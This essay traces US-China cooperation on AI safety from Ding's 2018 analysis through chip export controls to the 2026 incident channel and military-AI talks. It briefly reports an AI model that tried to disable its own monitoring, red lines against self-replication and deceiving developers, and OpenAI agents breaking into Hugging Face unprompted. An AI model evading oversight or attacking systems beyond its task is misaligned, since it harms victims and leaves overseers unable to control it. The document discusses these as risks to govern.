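In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding of the Future of Humanity Institute gave the English-speaking safety community a better picture of Chinese AI policy. He showed that the 2017 plan built on several earlier policies and that Chinese companies had already been investing in AI for years. The central government gave direction, but ministries, technology companies, university laboratories and local governments pursued their own interests under the same slogan. For example, a city might subsidise an AI park mainly to attract employers.

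In Ding's account, China has many semi-independent actors rather than a single, centrally run AGI effort, which changes who has to agree for coordination to work. Foreign researchers can build ties with a Chinese company or university directly, but a deal with China's leaders, which would be enough if they ran a single effort, may not bind everyone who has the chips. The Foresight report had advised Western groups to seek promises from China's political leaders, but Ding's evidence suggests they also needed to ask who would carry those promises out.

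Ding also compared the two countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. His index gave China 17 points and the United States 33, with China ahead only on data. Any such total depends on how its author weights the parts, and later developments made China's position weaker than the total suggested. Developers trained the first large language models mostly on public internet text, which anyone could collect, so China's advantage in data about its own consumers helped less than expected, while its weakness in chips mattered far more.

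A 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and a government think tank examined the Asilomar principles in detail and called for strong regulation. Ding cited the book to counter many Westerners' assumption that nobody in China was discussing AI safety.

### Openings in 2018 and 2019

In October 2018 the search company Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which it left in 2020. According to press reports at the time, Baidu cited the cost of membership and financial pressure, though US-China relations were also deteriorating. Its departure left the main industry forum on responsible AI without a Chinese member, but it ended no binding commitments because the Partnership could not impose any.

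On 22 May 2019, the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and six other states adopted principles on AI, including fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. China is not a member and did not sign, but in June it joined the rest of the G20 group of large economies in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD's text. The United States and China had therefore accepted the same language on AI within three weeks, though it was general and not binding.

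The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May with leading universities and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The signatories called for global cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The OECD principles mention neither subject, so the Chinese institutions' stated concerns were closer to those of Western safety groups than Western governments' were. The Academy could not enforce the principles on its partners, who did not have to report on compliance.

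The American National Academies and Britain's Royal Society brought together 45 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and the European Commission. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence: An International Dialogue* (2019) summarises the discussion. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, argued that the best subjects for cooperation were those where countries shared incentives, such as making AI safe, predictable and robust. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology suggested pooling medical data, because precision medicine research may need more patients than one country can supply.

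The experts were much less hopeful about treaties. Some thought differences between political systems and a lack of trust would obstruct global trade agreements on AI. Governments could also claim the national security exemption in trade law whenever another country challenged their AI rules. Scientists from different countries were already working together, but there were few formal ways to agree on norms.

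In October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a more sensitive set of talks on AI and national security. These were Track II talks, in which experts from different countries meet without speaking officially for their governments. The leaders of the talks had good access to officials because John Allen, Brookings' president, was a retired general and Fu Ying of Tsinghua was a former deputy foreign minister. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how closely people should supervise such weapons.

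### Tse's proposal

At the Foresight Institute's meeting in June 2019, Brian Tse of GovAI tried to turn this goodwill into a programme. In his summary, which appears in the report by Duettmann and her co-authors, he recommends that Chinese and foreign AI developers work together on accidents, misuse, racing and sharing the benefits of AI widely. They could do so through laboratory partnerships, industry and academic consortia, and communities of experts.

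Tse focused on developers because he expected their contacts to continue even when governments quarreled. AI researchers shared methods and professional values across borders, and he thought technical work on reducing risk would be less controversial than politics. He could also cite Xi Jinping's encouraging statement to a 2018 conference in Shanghai that China was willing to join other countries in developing AI and ensuring its security. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had also called for cooperation alongside healthy competition.

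Tse also noted that nothing connected the few Chinese groups working on AGI safety with the more than ten abroad, and proposed a new initiative to build partnerships. The group left some hard questions open, including which international forum would suit the two countries best, whether China might start a huge AGI project, and whether its researchers would share safety techniques with the world.

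Tse helped to fill the gap by founding Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and international cooperation. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments, and in 2025 several Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Foreigners now have many more people in China to talk to, so a shortage of Chinese experts is a less likely explanation for the lack of a working link between the two governments.

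### The case against technical exchange

By the time Tse spoke, many people in Washington considered contact with Chinese AI researchers dangerous in itself. The two countries had been raising tariffs against each other since 2018. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking American officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. In April, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft researchers had written papers on subjects such as face analysis and machine reading with colleagues at a Chinese military university.

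Exchanges are difficult because a general method can be used for many purposes. Tse acknowledged the worry that even a well-intended exchange might lead to uses that damaged another country's security. Safety research carries the same risk. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI from people's judgments of its behaviour, partly to make future systems safer. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT a useful product, and developers around the world, including in China, adopted it. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer for most purposes, but it is also more useful to an army.

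This argument applies much less to some kinds of cooperation. If an American company tells a Chinese one that a model tried to disable its own monitoring, the warning helps both companies avoid an accident and gives neither a weapon. Sharing the monitoring software would give away more. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose subjects carefully, but a weak reason to avoid all contact.

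In October 2019 the US Commerce Department placed 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which stops American companies from selling them certain goods and technology without a licence. Eight were technology companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, some of China's best-known AI developers. The department cited the organisations' role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The listing also affected the partnerships between laboratories that Tse had recommended. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research collaboration with iFlytek in 2020.

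### Scientists, a summit and a statement on nuclear weapons

Contacts among experts continued. In October 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work in North America, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who work in China, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England. At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

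The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had published the 2019 principles, helped host that meeting. Fu Ying signed the statement, as did Gillian Hadfield, who had reported on international cooperation at the National Academies in 2019. The scientists could not enforce their red lines, and developers have since come close to crossing at least one, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to attack it.

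Governments moved toward cooperation for about a year. Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed that governments would help test new models before release.

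Later that month, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to hold official talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office. The two countries cooperated slightly more at the United Nations, where in 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries benefit from AI.

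That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the leaders had agreed on a specific limit to the use of AI, and it was probably easy to accept, since neither wanted to let a machine launch a nuclear war. The statement included no way to check compliance.

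### Restricting the chips

At the same time, the United States was trying to slow China's progress. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them.

The rule was easy to avoid because a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two conditions: it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced the data rate to 400 gigabytes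 a second and legally sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with its next chip. The department closed this gap in October 2023, but the chips were already in China. At the end of 2024, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on 2,048 of the later modified chips came close to the best American systems.

People disagree about what DeepSeek's success shows about the export controls. The company used its chips very efficiently, which suggests that shortages encourage ingenuity. But it relied on hardware that a better rule would have blocked, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that access to chips was his main problem. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

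US export restrictions also affected companies that had shown interest in safety. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military. A company can test its models carefully and also sell to an army, but other Chinese developers could see that signing an international promise had not protected Zhipu.

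President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip under licence. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Chinese companies placed few orders, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips. If those efforts succeed, the United States will lose much of the influence its export controls now give it. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

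On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the Commerce Department moved to close another gap, the renting of American chips in data centres outside China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. Two weeks later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, as 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

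### The 2026 dialogue

The governments resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, at a briefing covered by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Different officials, from the foreign ministry and the White House, had run the 2024 Geneva talks, so the new dialogue apparently built little on them.

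Putting AI in the trade talks has advantages. The negotiators meet regularly, report to their presidents and have already reached agreements together. But they specialize in tariffs, and either government could withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on soybeans or chips. The trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend it.

At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry, however, kept writing "AI". This difference would matter in a treaty that had to define what it covered.

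The channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash would each require a different official.

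A further problem is that a government can report only what its companies have discovered. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that the company identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. No one would have used a hotline during that week unless the victim had. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

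Trump and Xi appeared to make another advance when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems.

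The new understanding is therefore broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence that China accepts it is much weaker. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Either government could claim human involvement even if an officer had to approve 600 machine-selected targets in an hour, with six seconds for each. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

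### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, but that was apparently not the promised exchange. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November and reports that officials had been preparing the agenda and the list of participants. Neither government appears to have confirmed by the start of December that the two countries met this deadline, the first they had set themselves. The meeting may have taken place quietly or been postponed.

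### Did small steps lead to larger ones?

The Foresight Institute's 2018 report had advised the two countries to begin with concrete, low-stakes issues and build from there. Measured against Tse's four issues, the results eight years later are uneven:

| Issue | Agreed by both governments | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | An incident channel | Published rules on what to report and to whom |
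| Misuse | General statements on risk, and human control of nuclear weapons | Joint action against hackers or weapon makers |
| Racing | Nothing | Any limit on the pace of development |
| Sharing benefits | Two UN resolutions | Binding promises of money or access |

Among the channels Tse proposed, expert communities did best. The overlap between the 2019 meetings and the 2024 red lines is good evidence that early contacts helped later ones, at least among scientists. Consortia did worse after Baidu left the Partnership on AI, and the Frontier Model Forum has only American members. Partnerships between laboratories did worst, although Tse had expected political tension to affect developers less than governments.

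Official agreements are harder to trace back to small first steps. Driverless cars, the 2018 report's best example, played no visible part in them. The leaders' most specific agreement concerned nuclear weapons, where the stakes are very high. It was possible because it required neither country to give up anything it wanted. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks may have helped by giving officials wording that had already been tested, but both governments had their own reasons to say the same thing.

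This suggests revising the advice so that negotiators look for promises that are easy to keep, even on the most dangerous subjects, and need not start with unimportant ones. The drawback, as with the Windfall Clause, is that a promise that is easy to keep is weak evidence of later conduct. Some people still recommend the original method. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen, discussing farm products, suggests that the two countries begin with something relatively easy, to build trust.

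### Cooperation or a lead

Those who prioritize a lead over China have a safety argument as well as a military one, since a longer lead lets the leader take more care in the 2013 race model. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that well-enforced chip controls could determine whether China obtains the most powerful AI at the same time as the United States and its allies. Bessent argues more narrowly that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

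A lead in AI may also make talks easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him room to approve discussions with China. This is plausible, because a government that feared it was losing would distrust any proposal to slow down. Chan still considers an arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

But a longer lead protects against accidents only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and Trump has suggested that he won't. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

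The case for cooperation rests on dangers that neither country can protect itself from by leading in AI, such as an AI system that escapes control or a terrorist who uses one to make a biological weapon. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people will keep meaningful control over their future only if a global security system keeps competing powers stable enough to work on the problem, even if they remain rivals.

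China's offer to cooperate on safety can have value even if its motives are mixed. Sceptics can argue that China makes the offer partly because it is behind and wants the chip controls lifted. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) combines Xi's appeal to keep AI under human control with a complaint about the new export rules. But a country that is behind also has good reason to fear what a careless frontrunner might release, and the United States can test the offer on matters that don't involve chips.

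The two positions conflict most over an agreement to slow down, because only that would require the leader to give up part of its lead, and much less over testing. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each could impose similar tests on its own companies without inspecting the other's data centres. China already requires developers to register public chatbots with its internet regulator, though the checks focus heavily on political content. In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary, so an American negotiator could offer only what the companies were already willing to do.
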